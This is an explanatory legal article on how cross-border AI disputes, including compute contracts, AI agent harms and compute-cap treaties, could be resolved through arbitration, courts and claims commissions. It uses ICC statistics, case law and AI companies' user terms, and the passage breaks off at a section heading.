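# International arbitration and other forums for cross-border AI disputes

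## The disputes, the forums and three test cases

In international arbitration, private judges called arbitrators decide a cross-border dispute in place of a national court. Their power comes from an agreement between the parties or from a treaty, and their decision, called the award, binds the parties. Such disputes can also go to a national court, to an international court such as the International Court of Justice, or to a claims commission, which states set up, usually after a war or a disaster, to work through many claims at once.

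Disputes about artificial intelligence easily cross borders. A developer in one country may rent a data centre in a second, fill it with chips from a third and sell the system to customers in many others. If the chips arrive late or the system does damage, several countries will have a connection to the loss, but none may have jurisdiction over everyone involved. Who decides the dispute then depends largely on what the parties agreed beforehand, and many parties will have no such agreement.

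Many cross-border business disputes already go to arbitration. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation based in Paris, runs one of the leading arbitration institutions. It registered 881 new cases under its arbitration rules in 2025, with parties from 147 countries and territories (ICC 2026). A state or state-owned body was a party in 14% of them. Construction and energy accounted for 43% of the new cases, and telecoms and specialised technologies for 5%. ICC does not list AI as a sector, and a dispute over a late data centre would probably count as construction, so we cannot tell from these figures how many AI disputes arbitrators already hear.

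The law firm Freshfields, in *AI's industrial revolution*, expects more arbitrations in 2026 over chips, data centres and energy. Freshfields has an arbitration practice and therefore an interest in that forecast, but its reasoning is plausible. The projects are expensive, they tie companies together for years, and governments keep intervening with subsidies and export controls. The Boston arbitrator Philip O'Neill (2026), in *AI-driven disputes and the limits of traditional arbitral frameworks*, argues that AI also raises new substantive questions about the reliability of systems, sellers' representations about them and decisions based on probabilities. He may well be right, though a national judge would face the same questions.

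### Three kinds of dispute

In a contract dispute, the two sides have dealt with each other before. Their contract sets out what each owes the other and usually specifies which country's law applies and who will decide any dispute.

An injured person or company may have no contract with whoever caused the harm. English-speaking lawyers call most of these tort claims. The parties have not chosen a forum in advance, so the claimant normally starts in a national court. They can still agree to arbitrate after the harm occurs, but a defendant who expects to do better in court, or expects the claimant not to sue, has little reason to agree.

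Treaties and the general rules of international law govern disputes between states. No court has automatic power over a state that another state accuses, so here too a court needs the states' agreement, which is typically in the treaty itself.

Some claims span these categories. For example, a private company may bring a claim against the government of a foreign country where it invested, often relying on a promise in a treaty that the company did not sign.

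### Three invented test cases

The cases below are invented, one for each kind of dispute, and their figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

In the compute contract case, an AI developer buys 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity abroad for $1.2 billion a year. The government of the chip-exporting country then refuses an export licence, which delays delivery by six months. At the contract price, the missing capacity is worth $600 million. The developer's actual loss could be smaller if it pays nothing for capacity it does not receive, or larger if it has to rent elsewhere at a higher price or releases a model late. The supplier blames the government, while the developer argues that the supplier promised a delivery date and took on the risk of delay.

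In the agent incident case, a company in one country sells an AI agent (software that carries out tasks on its own) that disrupts payments in three other countries. The disruption costs 200,000 people and firms a total of $400 million, or $2,000 each on average. They have no contract with the seller. The average loss is less than the smallest claim in any case that ICC registered in 2025 (just under $2,500) and far below the median of $5 million. Hardly anyone would pursue $2,000 abroad alone, so a forum is useful to these victims only if it can hear their claims together.

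The inspection case concerns a treaty that caps the computing power each member state may use to train AI models. Inspectors find that one state used 40% more computing power than it declared. The state replies that the excess was not used for training. The chips might, for example, have been running finished models for users.

The 40% is the gap between the declaration and the finding. It does not by itself show whether the state broke the cap, because that depends on what the chips were doing. Suppose the state declared training equal to 80% of the cap. If all the excess was training, the true figure is 112% and the state is in breach, but if none of it was, the state is well within the limit. Had it declared less than about 71% of the cap, it would be under the limit even if all the excess was training, although the treaty might treat a false declaration as a breach in itself.

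### Who decides, and where the power comes from

In a negotiation the parties decide for themselves, and nothing binds them until they sign a settlement. In mediation, a neutral person helps them reach a settlement but cannot impose one, and either side can withdraw.

Expert determination produces a binding answer, usually to a narrow technical question. The developer and the supplier in the compute contract case might let an engineer decide whether a hall of servers passed its acceptance test. The engineer's power comes from the parties' contract, and the result binds them as a term of that contract. Arbitrators also draw their power from an agreement, but they can decide the whole dispute, including questions of law, and their award has a legal status that courts in most countries recognise.

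In 2025, ICC's centre for amicable settlement received 36 mediation cases and 25 cases under its expert rules, far fewer than the 881 arbitrations. These figures don't cover all mediation, because parties can negotiate and mediate without registering anything with ICC.

The state appoints the judges of a national court and gives them their power, so a claimant can sue there without the defendant's agreement. The case needs only a connection that the court's own law accepts, such as the defendant's home or the place of the harm. The judgment binds the parties, but on its own it has legal effect only within the state's territory.

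International courts also depend on consent. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the International Court of Justice's 15 judges for nine-year terms, according to the Peace Palace Library's *International Court of Justice*. The International Court of Justice's *How the Court Works* (2023) lists three ways states accept its jurisdiction: a special agreement about one dispute, a clause in a treaty, or a declaration accepting jurisdiction in advance over disputes with other states that have made one. The Court's judgments bind the states in the case. It can also give UN bodies advisory opinions on legal questions, but these are generally not binding.

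The instrument that creates a claims commission gives it its power and determines who sits on it, whose claims it hears and whom its decisions bind. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis, is the best-known claims commission still operating.

States can also use inquiry, in which a neutral body establishes the facts, or conciliation, in which a commission proposes terms that the states may refuse. The United Nations' *Handbook on the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes between States* (1992) describes both. Inquiry would suit much of the inspection case, because the two sides disagree about a fact before they disagree about law. A treaty may also create a body to monitor compliance, with whatever powers the member states give it.

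### One arbitration, from claim to supervising court

Suppose the compute contract provides for ICC arbitration before three arbitrators, with its seat in Singapore. The seat is the legal home of the arbitration, so Singapore's courts supervise the process wherever the hearings take place.

The developer first sends the supplier a notice of claim stating the missed date and the sum claimed. Many contracts require such a notice, and a period of negotiation, before either side may start a case. If the talks fail, the developer files a Request for Arbitration. ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 1 June, require the request to describe the dispute, the remedy the developer wants and the arbitration agreement it relies on. The arbitration begins on the day the ICC secretariat receives the request. The supplier then has 30 days to answer, with extensions possible, and may add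 counterclaims, perhaps for unpaid fees. If the supplier does not answer or refuses to take part, the case goes ahead without it.

A developer that cannot wait for a tribunal may ask for an emergency arbitrator, who can order temporary measures in about 15 days. The developer might ask the arbitrator to stop the supplier from promising the first working servers to another customer. Of the 25 emergency orders that the ICC counted in 2025, 15 dismissed the request, six granted it in full and four granted it in part.

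Each side then nominates one arbitrator, and the ICC International Court of Arbitration appoints the third, who presides, unless the parties have agreed on another method. The Court administers the case but leaves the decision to the arbitrators. It confirms arbitrators, rules on objections to them and checks their draft awards. Every arbitrator must be independent of both sides and disclose anything that might raise a reasonable doubt. Parties filed 38 challenges to arbitrators in 2025, and the Court accepted two.

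Within 30 days of receiving the file, the tribunal holds a conference with the parties on how to run the case, and sets a timetable then or soon after. From then on, neither side may add a claim without permission. Older ICC rules required terms of reference, a document that the tribunal drew up at the start. Claudia Salomon, president of the ICC Court, explains in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability* (2026) that the document is now optional. Tribunals already had that choice in more than 1,000 fast-track cases, and they drew one up in fewer than 25.

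The parties then exchange written arguments, documents, and witness and expert statements, and the tribunal may appoint experts of its own. In the compute contract case, it would want to know when the supplier applied for the export licence and whether other chips would have been suitable. The tribunal holds a hearing if either party asks for one. It is private unless the tribunal and the parties agree to let others in.

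After the hearing, the arbitrators draft an award with reasons. A majority decides, and if there is no majority, the presiding arbitrator decides alone. The ICC Court must approve the draft before the award is issued. ICC's *Arbitration Procedure* presents this step as distinctive of its system. The Court can require changes of form and raise points of substance, but the arbitrators still make the decision. In 2025 the Court approved 607 drafts, all but 12 of them with points for the arbitrators to consider, and sent 67 back for more work.

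The process is slow by the standards of the AI industry. Cases that ended in a final award in 2025 took a median of 23 months and an average of 27. By then the six-month delay would be long over, and the developer would be arguing about money rather than chips. ICC has faster tracks, including an expedited procedure meant to produce an award within six months of the first conference. In 2025, 65% of expedited awards came out on or around that limit. The procedure applies automatically only to small disputes (up to $4 million, for arbitration agreements made since 1 June 2026), but Salomon reports that some parties have chosen it for disputes worth hundreds of millions. A newer track provides for an award in three months if all parties agree to use it.

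Many arbitrations are withdrawn before a final award. The ICC recorded 346 such withdrawals in 2025, compared with 444 final awards. In 89% of the withdrawals, both sides asked for it, or one asked and nobody objected. Many of these cases presumably settled, and if so, the arbitration helped by making it clearer what the parties would face without a deal.

Singapore's courts have a limited role. The country's arbitration statute builds on the Model Law, a template for modern national arbitration laws from the UN's commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2008). Under the Model Law, a court may intervene only where the text provides for it. For example, it can appoint an arbitrator when the agreed method fails, and it can review a tribunal's early ruling that it has jurisdiction, meaning power over the dispute. If the developer had ignored the arbitration clause and gone to court, the supplier could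 have asked the judge to send the case to arbitration, and the judge would have had to do so unless the agreement was void or unworkable.

The loser has three months from receiving the award to ask the court to set it aside. Under the Model Law it must show one of a few defects:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
- the loser had no proper notice or could not present its case;
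- the award went beyond what the parties had submitted to arbitration;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement or from the law.

The court may also set aside an award if local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if the award conflicts with public policy. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not enough, so a supplier who thinks the arbitrators misread the contract has no appeal under the Model Law. Companies like this finality, but it also means that a wrong decision in a $600 million dispute can stand. Collecting the money in another country is a separate step that depends on enforcement treaties.

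### The forums side by side

Investor-state arbitration follows similar stages but starts from a different kind of consent. In an investment treaty, a state promises to treat the other country's investors fairly and to arbitrate if they complain. An investor accepts that offer by filing a claim, often at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes. Reza Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, cites a UN estimate that data centres made up more than 20% of global greenfield investment (projects built from scratch) in 2025, and expects claims to follow as states regulate AI. Technology companies already use this route. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* describes a pending case in which Huawei seeks damages from Sweden, under the China-Sweden investment treaty, for excluding it from the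 country's 5G network.

The table gives the usual position in each forum. A particular contract or treaty can change the details.

| Forum | Who can claim | Against whom | Basis of consent | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | A party to the contract | The other party | Contract clause or later agreement | A binding answer to a technical question, often a figure |
| Commercial arbitration | A party to the arbitration agreement | Another party to it, which may be a state | Contract clause or later agreement | Money, a declaration of rights, an order to perform |
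| Investor-state arbitration | A foreign investor | The host state | The state's offer in a treaty, contract or statute, which the investor accepts | Mostly compensation |
| National courts, including specialist courts | Anyone with a claim the court can hear | People and companies within its jurisdiction; foreign states only where immunity allows | None needed, though a contract may choose the court | Damages, injunctions, declarations |
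| International Court of Justice | A state | Another state | Special agreement, treaty clause or other acceptance | A finding of breach, an order to stop, reparation |
| Claims commission | Whoever the founding instrument admits | Usually a state or a fund | Agreement between states or, rarely, a Security Council decision | Compensation |
| Treaty body | Usually a member state | Another member state | The treaty itself | Findings, recommendations, any sanctions the treaty allows |

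A single event can fall under several rows. Victims in the agent incident case might sue the seller in the courts of the three countries where payments failed. None of them could go to the International Court of Justice, which has no jurisdiction over claims by private people or companies. But the Court's *The Court at a glance* explains that a state may take up the case of its own national against another state, which turns it into a dispute between the two states. The three governments would still need the consent of the seller's home state, and would have to show that the state itself, not just a company on its territory, had broken an international obligation. If all four governments wanted to close the matter, they could create a claims commission to handle the 200,000 losses together.

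## Consent: who can be brought before a tribunal

A tribunal has power over a party only if that party has consented. Consent covers particular people, disputes and a particular forum, and a claim has to fall within all of those limits. In the compute contract case, the arbitration clause binds the developer and the supplier, but not the government that refused the export licence or the company that made the chips, even if one of them caused the whole delay.

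A party cannot withdraw its consent once a dispute arises. Most legal systems treat an arbitration clause as a separate agreement inside the contract. A supplier that says the developer tricked it into the deal must therefore normally argue this before the arbitrators, because the alleged fraud concerns the whole contract and not the clause in particular.

### How companies and states agree

Parties to commercial arbitration usually consent through a clause in a contract. Courts tend to read broad clauses generously, so a clause that refers to all disputes "in connection with" a contract will usually cover a claim for negligence or misrepresentation between the same two companies.

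Parties with no contract can sign a submission agreement after the event that names the dispute and the rules. The seller in the agent incident case could offer one to every victim, but each victim would have to accept it or authorise somebody else to accept it on their behalf.

In an investment treaty, the state consents to arbitration first, through what the Swedish Supreme Court describes as a standing offer (Högsta domstolen, 2026). The investor may not have existed when the two states signed the treaty. In 1995 the arbitrator Jan Paulsson called this arrangement "arbitration without privity", meaning arbitration between parties with no contract with each other.

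Article 36 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice sets out how a dispute between states can come before the Court. One route is a clause in a treaty, which normally covers only disputes about that treaty. Ukraine sued Russia under the Genocide Convention in 2022, and in 2024 the Court held that the Convention's clause gave it no power to decide whether the invasion was lawful. It agreed to consider only Ukraine's request for a ruling that no credible evidence showed Ukraine committing genocide in the Donbas. An AI treaty could have the same problem. If the clause in the inspection case covered disputes about the cap on training but not about declarations, the Court could not rule on a false declaration as such.

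About seventy states have also accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance by a general declaration. These declarations are reciprocal, so a state facing a claim may rely on an exception in the other side's declaration as well as in its own. Some exclude disputes about armed conflict or national defence, and a state might try to extend that exclusion to military computing. Neither the United States nor China has a declaration in force, so a dispute between them could reach the Court only through a treaty clause or a new agreement. A state can also accept a case after the other side has filed it, as France did when Djibouti sued in 2006.

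The International Court of Justice requires a state's consent to be clear, but it does not require a particular form. In 2020 it agreed to hear Guyana's case against Venezuela based on a 1966 agreement that did not name the Court. The agreement let the UN Secretary-General choose how to settle the dispute if the two states could not agree on a method, and in 2018 he chose the Court.

### Borrowing consent from another treaty

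Investment treaties often contain a most-favoured-nation clause, in which a state promises to treat the other country's investors no worse than investors from any third country. Investors have long used these clauses to claim the better protections in the state's other treaties. Using them to claim a better forum is much more contested, because the state never offered that forum to those investors directly.

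In *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000), a tribunal let an Argentine investor use a most-favoured-nation clause to rely on Spain's treaty with Chile and skip a required period in the Spanish courts. The tribunal in *Plama v. Bulgaria* (2005) held that such a clause does not import another treaty's arbitration provisions unless its wording "leaves no doubt" that the states intended this. In *Garanti Koza v. Turkmenistan* (2013), the tribunal saw no reason why a British investor could not rely on consent that Turkmenistan had given in another treaty. Wolters Kluwer's *Same but Different?* describes the decisions since then as markedly divided.

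The Swedish Supreme Court entered this debate on 26 June 2026. Zaza Okuashvili, a citizen of both Britain and Georgia, alleges that the Georgian authorities mistreated his companies. The British-Georgian treaty sends disputes to ICSID, but the ICSID convention bars individuals from suing a state of which they are citizens. So he filed at the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC), relying on Georgia's treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, which lets investors choose between ICSID, the ICC and the SCC. A majority of the tribunal accepted the case in 2022, but the Svea Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court reasoned that replacing ICSID with the SCC would undermine the British treaty's choice of an exclusive forum.

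Sweden's Supreme Court, Högsta domstolen, agreed with Okuashvili on the main point. Citing the Guyana judgment, the judges held that a state's consent must be unequivocal but need not take any particular form. The British treaty's most-favoured-nation article expressly applies, "for the avoidance of doubt", to Articles 1 to 11, including Article 8, which covers disputes. The judges then compared the two arbitration schemes as wholes. The Belgian-Luxembourg treaty has a longer waiting period and no option of conciliation, but they gave more weight to its choice of three institutions.

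An investor who borrows a dispute-resolution scheme must accept all of it. Okuashvili therefore had to send Georgia a detailed account of the dispute and then wait six months. The tribunal had excused the wait because talks looked hopeless. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the wait could be excused back to the Court of Appeal, so the tribunal's jurisdiction is still unsettled.

The ruling departs from *Plama* less than it may appear to. A clause that lists the treaty's disputes article by number, expressly to avoid doubt, arguably passes the *Plama* test. With vaguer wording, Okuashvili might well have lost. States that dislike the result can exclude it in a sentence, as the EU and Canada did in their 2016 trade agreement. But many older treaties remain in force, and by the SCC's count 121 bilateral treaties designate Sweden or the SCC for investor disputes. A foreign data-centre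 owner whose own treaty has a weak arbitration clause now has good reason to read the host state's other treaties.

Inside the EU, even an express offer to arbitrate may have no effect. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Achmea* (2018) that arbitration clauses in investment treaties between member states are incompatible with EU law. EAPIL's *Is a Swedish Arbitral Award Ever Final After Achmea?* (2025) describes a case in which investors lost, had to pay all the costs, and then relied on EU law to challenge the award. They argued that the arbitration clause was contrary to Swedish public policy, although both sides had taken part in the arbitration.

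### What the law allows arbitrators to decide

Even if every party consents, arbitrators cannot decide a dispute unless it is arbitrable, meaning that the law allows arbitration of that kind of case. The rules vary by country. German law allows arbitration of any claim involving an economic interest, while Swedish law allows it for matters the parties could settle between themselves. No country lets arbitrators convict anyone of a crime, and a company cannot take a regulator's fine to arbitration merely because it has an arbitration clause with its customers.

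More kinds of dispute have become open to arbitration over time. In *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler* (1985), the US Supreme Court allowed arbitrators to decide antitrust claims arising from an international contract, although antitrust law also protects the public. Most countries would allow arbitration of the damages claims in the compute contract and agent incident cases if the parties agreed to it.

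Legislators sometimes protect particular claimants instead of excluding a whole subject from arbitration. A 2022 US statute lets people with sexual assault or harassment claims go to court despite an earlier arbitration agreement. Field (2025), in *Roblox Can't Get Teen Grooming Suit Arbitrated*, reports that a California judge applied it to a boy who said a predator had targeted him on the gaming platform Roblox. The judge rejected the argument that the statute covers only workplaces. Some families say chatbots engaged their children in sexual conversations, and they may also invoke the statute. Their case would be harder, since a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output can count as harassment.

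### People and companies that did not sign

Courts sometimes bind a company that never signed the arbitration clause. Suppose the supplier in the compute contract case is a subsidiary with no money, and its parent negotiated the contract and ran the project. The developer will want to bring the parent into the arbitration, and might do so by showing that the subsidiary signed as the parent's agent or that the parent used the subsidiary as a front. French courts have also accepted that companies in a group may become parties by helping to negotiate and perform a contract. The Indian Supreme Court endorsed a version of this idea in 2023, but an English court rejected it in 2004.

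In the United States, a judge may stop a company from claiming rights under a contract while avoiding its arbitration clause. Those who did not sign the contract can sometimes use this doctrine, called estoppel, to demand arbitration. The Supreme Court held in *GE Energy v. Outokumpu* (2020) that the New York Convention does not prevent them from doing so.

AI companies' partners have tried to force claims into arbitration under user terms that they did not write. Google asked a Texas court to send parents' claims to arbitration under the terms of the chatbot company Character.AI, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025). Microsoft failed in a similar attempt when ChatGPT users accused it of holding OpenAI back by tying the company to Microsoft's cloud, as Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*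 reports.

It is less certain whether a dead user's relatives are bound by the user's arbitration agreement. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that an employee's arbitration agreement also bound relatives suing over his death, because their claim depended on his. Ohio's highest court had ruled the opposite way in 2007, treating the relatives' claim as their own.

None of these doctrines helps much with strangers to the contract. A shopkeeper whose payments failed in the agent incident case did not negotiate the seller's contracts, claims no rights under them and is not part of the seller's corporate group, so neither can force the other to arbitrate.

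### The terms that users accept

Users of AI products, unlike third parties, have often agreed to terms of use. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK must arbitrate disputes individually through National Arbitration and Mediation, a private US provider. They can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and small claims courts remain available. The terms also bar class actions and, as far as the law allows, limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

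When at least 25 people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the provider groups them in batches of up to 50. If the 200,000 victims of the agent incident had all been users who accepted these terms and had claimed together, their claims would fill 4,000 batches, each with its own arbitrator. A cap of $100 each would limit the amount they could recover to $20 million of their $400 million loss.

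Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar cap but no arbitration clause, and send disputes to courts in San Francisco. According to a summary by the website Terms.Law, Character.AI requires individual arbitration through the US provider JAMS, with a 30-day right to opt out.

US judges first ask whether the user agreed to the terms. In October 2026 a federal judge in California refused to send a billing dispute over xAI's Grok chatbot to arbitration. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) explains that the link to the terms was at the bottom of the sign-up page, below the buttons. The customer had picked the second of four ways to sign up, so had no reason to read further. Another judge had found the same page inadequate in August, when xAI tried to move a privacy case to Texas. A box that users must tick would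 easily fix both problems, so these rulings probably give future users little protection.

Roblox has had mixed results enforcing its arbitration clause. National Law Review's *ARBITRATION UNLOCKED* (2026) reports that a federal court sent claims about children's data to arbitration after finding that Roblox had given conspicuous notice. In a different case, California Courts Newsroom's *9th Circuit says Roblox waived arbitration by litigating first* (2026) reports that an appeals court held that Roblox had lost its right to arbitrate by litigating for nearly a year first.

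The Character.AI litigation comes closer to the hard question of whether an arbitration clause binds an injured child. A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had forced her family into arbitration under terms her son supposedly accepted at 15, with liability capped at $100. She said the company then refused to take part. Her testimony is one side's account. The parents had earlier told the court that they had no practical choice but to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable. US courts generally allow a contract to leave that decision to arbitrators, so a family may have to begin an arbitration to challenge the clause.

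In October 2025 a Texas magistrate judge let one child's claims resume in court after the family reported that an arbitrator had found the claims fell outside the arbitration clause, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI had since agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. The arbitrator's finding does not bind a court or arbitrator in anyone else's case.

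Arbitration clauses have less effect when the claimant is not a user. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, report a suit by the heirs of an 83-year-old woman whom a ChatGPT user killed. A related federal case over her death and the user's is going ahead in court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Public authorities can sue too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe eight cases that US state attorneys general announced on one day in October. The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement did not bind a federal agency suing the employer, and a state attorney general could make a similar argument about a user's agreement.

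European consumers need not dispute whether they agreed to arbitration at sign-up, because OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let them go to their local courts under the law of the country where they live. A 1993 EU directive on unfair terms explains much of the difference. Under the directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties. Its list of potentially unfair terms includes clauses that hinder access to court by requiring certain kinds of arbitration. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Mostaza Claro* (2006) that a national court must annul an award based on an unfair arbitration clause even if the consumer did not object during the arbitration. Consumers can still choose arbitration once a dispute exists. Businesses get less protection, and OpenAI's European terms require disputes with business users to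 be resolved in San Francisco.

### Can arbitration serve people who never agreed?

Many people conclude from all this that arbitration has nothing to offer the victims of AI. The argument has four premises:

1. A tribunal has power only over parties that have agreed to it.
2. Most people whom an AI system harms have no agreement with the company responsible.
3. The company will not agree after the harm has happened.
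4. Nobody else can make a useful agreement on the victims' behalf.

Both sides must agree to arbitrate, but they need not agree at the same time. In an investment treaty, for example, a state can make an open offer to arbitrate years before it knows who will accept. Victims can likewise consent by filing a claim, but they still need the company's consent.

Most victims will have no contract, at least in cases like the agent incident. It is less certain whether the company would agree to arbitrate afterwards. A seller facing cases in three countries might prefer a single process, especially if their courts allow group claims.

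The garment industry provides a counterexample to the weakest claim, that nobody else can make a useful agreement. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They promised to make their suppliers accept independent inspections and repairs, and to agree on commercial terms that let factories pay for the work. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke those promises.

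In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers repair factories on time or helped to make the repairs affordable. The brands objected that the unions had not completed the Accord's dispute procedure. The tribunal rejected that objection in 2017, and both brands then settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories.

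The factory workers had signed nothing, but the arbitrations still benefited them. The settlements mostly paid for safer buildings and did not compensate people for past injuries; a separate fund paid the Rana Plaza victims. Because the cases settled, the tribunal never decided whether the brands had broken their promises. The Accord therefore shows that arbitration can help people who never agreed to it, but not that 200,000 strangers could use it to recover their losses.

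After two US Supreme Court rulings made it harder to sue companies in the United States over abuses abroad, some lawyers proposed a tribunal on business and human rights (Childress, 2014, *Is an International Arbitral Tribunal the Answer to International Human Rights Litigation?*). Two of them, Claes Cronstedt and Robert Thompson, later helped start the work that led to the 2019 Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration.

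The Hague Rules adapt UNCITRAL's ordinary arbitration rules to disputes between companies and people affected by their business. They provide for group claims, arbitrators with relevant expertise and protection for witnesses. Parties can adopt them in a contract or after a dispute arises. But the rules still require consent, so victims can use this better procedure only if the company has agreed to it.

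### Promises that outsiders could enforce

An AI company could sign its own version of the Accord. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies voluntarily committed to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below them. Nobody can take a company to arbitration for breaking those commitments, and the companies' user terms don't provide a way to do so either. OpenAI states that its terms are the entire agreement about its services, apart from any service-specific terms, and it expressly gives rights to no outsiders except its own affiliates, suppliers, licensors and distributors.

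A company would have to make the promise to somebody who can enforce it, perhaps a union, a consumer organisation or a group of large customers. An open offer to anyone harmed would reach more people but could expose the company to claims with no obvious limit, so a company would more likely name a few organisations and agree to the Hague Rules.

The promises would also have to be specific. The Accord's inspectors could check whether a factory had installed a fire door by the deadline. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" would be hard for arbitrators to enforce, especially if the company sets the threshold and can change it later. They could more easily enforce a promise to let a named evaluator test each new model for 30 days before release, to publish the results and to delay release if the model fails an agreed test. The agreement would have to state whether the arbitrators could order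 a delay or only award money, and what the money would be for when nobody has yet suffered a loss.

Without such an agreement, outsiders must find some other legal right. Elon Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI, argued that it broke conditions attached to his donations when it moved away from its nonprofit structure. In January 2026 a federal judge found that he had standing to try to enforce those conditions, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports. He lost in May because he had sued too late, according to Dechert (2026), the law firm that defended Microsoft in the case. Most people could not make his argument because they have not donated to an AI company.

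The law would allow an AI accord today, but getting companies to sign one is harder. The clothing brands signed theirs under intense public pressure after a disaster, and AI companies may see little reason to accept similar obligations before a disaster happens. Governments and large customers could apply some of that pressure by contracting only with AI companies that sign an arbitration agreement with an independent safety organisation.

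## Commercial arbitration of compute and AI supply contracts

Companies that build, equip and rent out data centres usually agree in advance how to settle disputes. But a project may involve half a dozen contracts, and their dispute clauses often conflict.

Anthropic agreed in August 2026 to buy $45 billion of computing power from the data-centre company Nscale, and Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* reports talks about another deal of the same size. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Data Centers in Dispute*, puts global investment in data centres at $555 billion as of May 2026, more than twice the 2022 level. Almost every dispute over these deals and projects is arbitrable, because it concerns money or performance between companies that could settle it themselves. Arbitrators can decide which company must pay when a project lacks a building permit or an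 export licence, although they cannot grant either.

### The contracts behind a data centre

In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl that is developing a large data centre in New Mexico, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. Rao's *Oracle force majeure on US data center showcases AI infrastructure risks* (2026) explains that local officials had delayed permits the project needed for its power, and that Oracle might try to postpone its lease payments. Many force majeure clauses do not excuse a party from paying, so a tenant in this position may do better to argue that no rent is due until the power arrives.

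The owner then hires a main contractor, who hires subcontractors. If the building is late, the parties argue about the cause. An owner that buys its own AI chips and receives them late may have to give the contractor more time and cover its extra costs. If the cooling fails after handover, the warranty may cover only a new cooling system and not the servers that overheated. WilmerHale also describes a court case over late steel at a data centre in Huntsville, Alabama. A firm near the bottom of the chain sued the steel subcontractor, the main contractor and the owners. The court dismissed the firm's non-contractual claims against the main contractor and the owners for the value of its work.

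Chips can arrive late or fail to work. Financier Worldwide's *Gigawatts and gridlock* (2026), by a team from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, warns that they can also be out of date by the time the building that will house them is ready. A buyer left with old chips has a weak claim unless the seller promised a newer model, because a bad bargain is not a breach of contract. A buyer's government can also block a purchase. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to cancel their orders for an Nvidia chip, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The buyers might then have claimed force majeure against the seller.

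In a hosting contract, customers put their own machines in another company's building. HBTPower invested more than $14 million in a bitcoin-mining site in Kentucky and shipped over 4,000 machines there before the site's operator, Mohawk Energy, expelled HBTPower. A JAMS arbitrator awarded HBTPower $51.5 million, according to DLA Piper (2026), the law firm that represented it. The award included damages for conversion, or treating another person's property as one's own. An AI company that keeps its own, much more expensive servers in a rented hall could face the same problem.

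Cloud customers rent computing power and often commit to a minimum payment whether or not they use it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure (OpenAI, 2025). A customer whose demand falls short may look for a fault in the service to justify paying less. White & Case's *Server wars* describes an older arbitration in which the education software company Blackboard had withheld more than $29 million from IBM under a contract for data-centre operations. The tribunal found that Blackboard had no right to withhold the money.

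Security failures also cause disputes. A customer of the cloud provider DigitalOcean lost $6.87 million in cryptocurrency to a hacker. The arbitrator found DigitalOcean not liable, relying on terms that divided responsibility for security between the company and its customers. A federal judge in New York upheld the award in March 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *Court Affirms DigitalOcean’s Arbitration Win in Crypto-Hack Case*, 2026).

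At the end of the supply chain, companies license AI models and build products on them. The developer may withdraw access for legal, security or commercial reasons. In September 2025, for instance, Anthropic stopped serving companies controlled by Chinese owners, wherever they operate. A customer that suddenly loses access would probably argue that the contract required more notice, and the developer would cite its right to suspend the service.

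Freshfields' *Building tomorrow's digital backbone* describes arbitration as the most common way to resolve disputes over data-centre projects, because the parties want confidentiality and arbitrators who understand engineering. Confidentiality also means that few awards on AI computing are published, so the closest precedents come from bitcoin mining, ordinary cloud services and energy projects.

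### What the arbitrators can order

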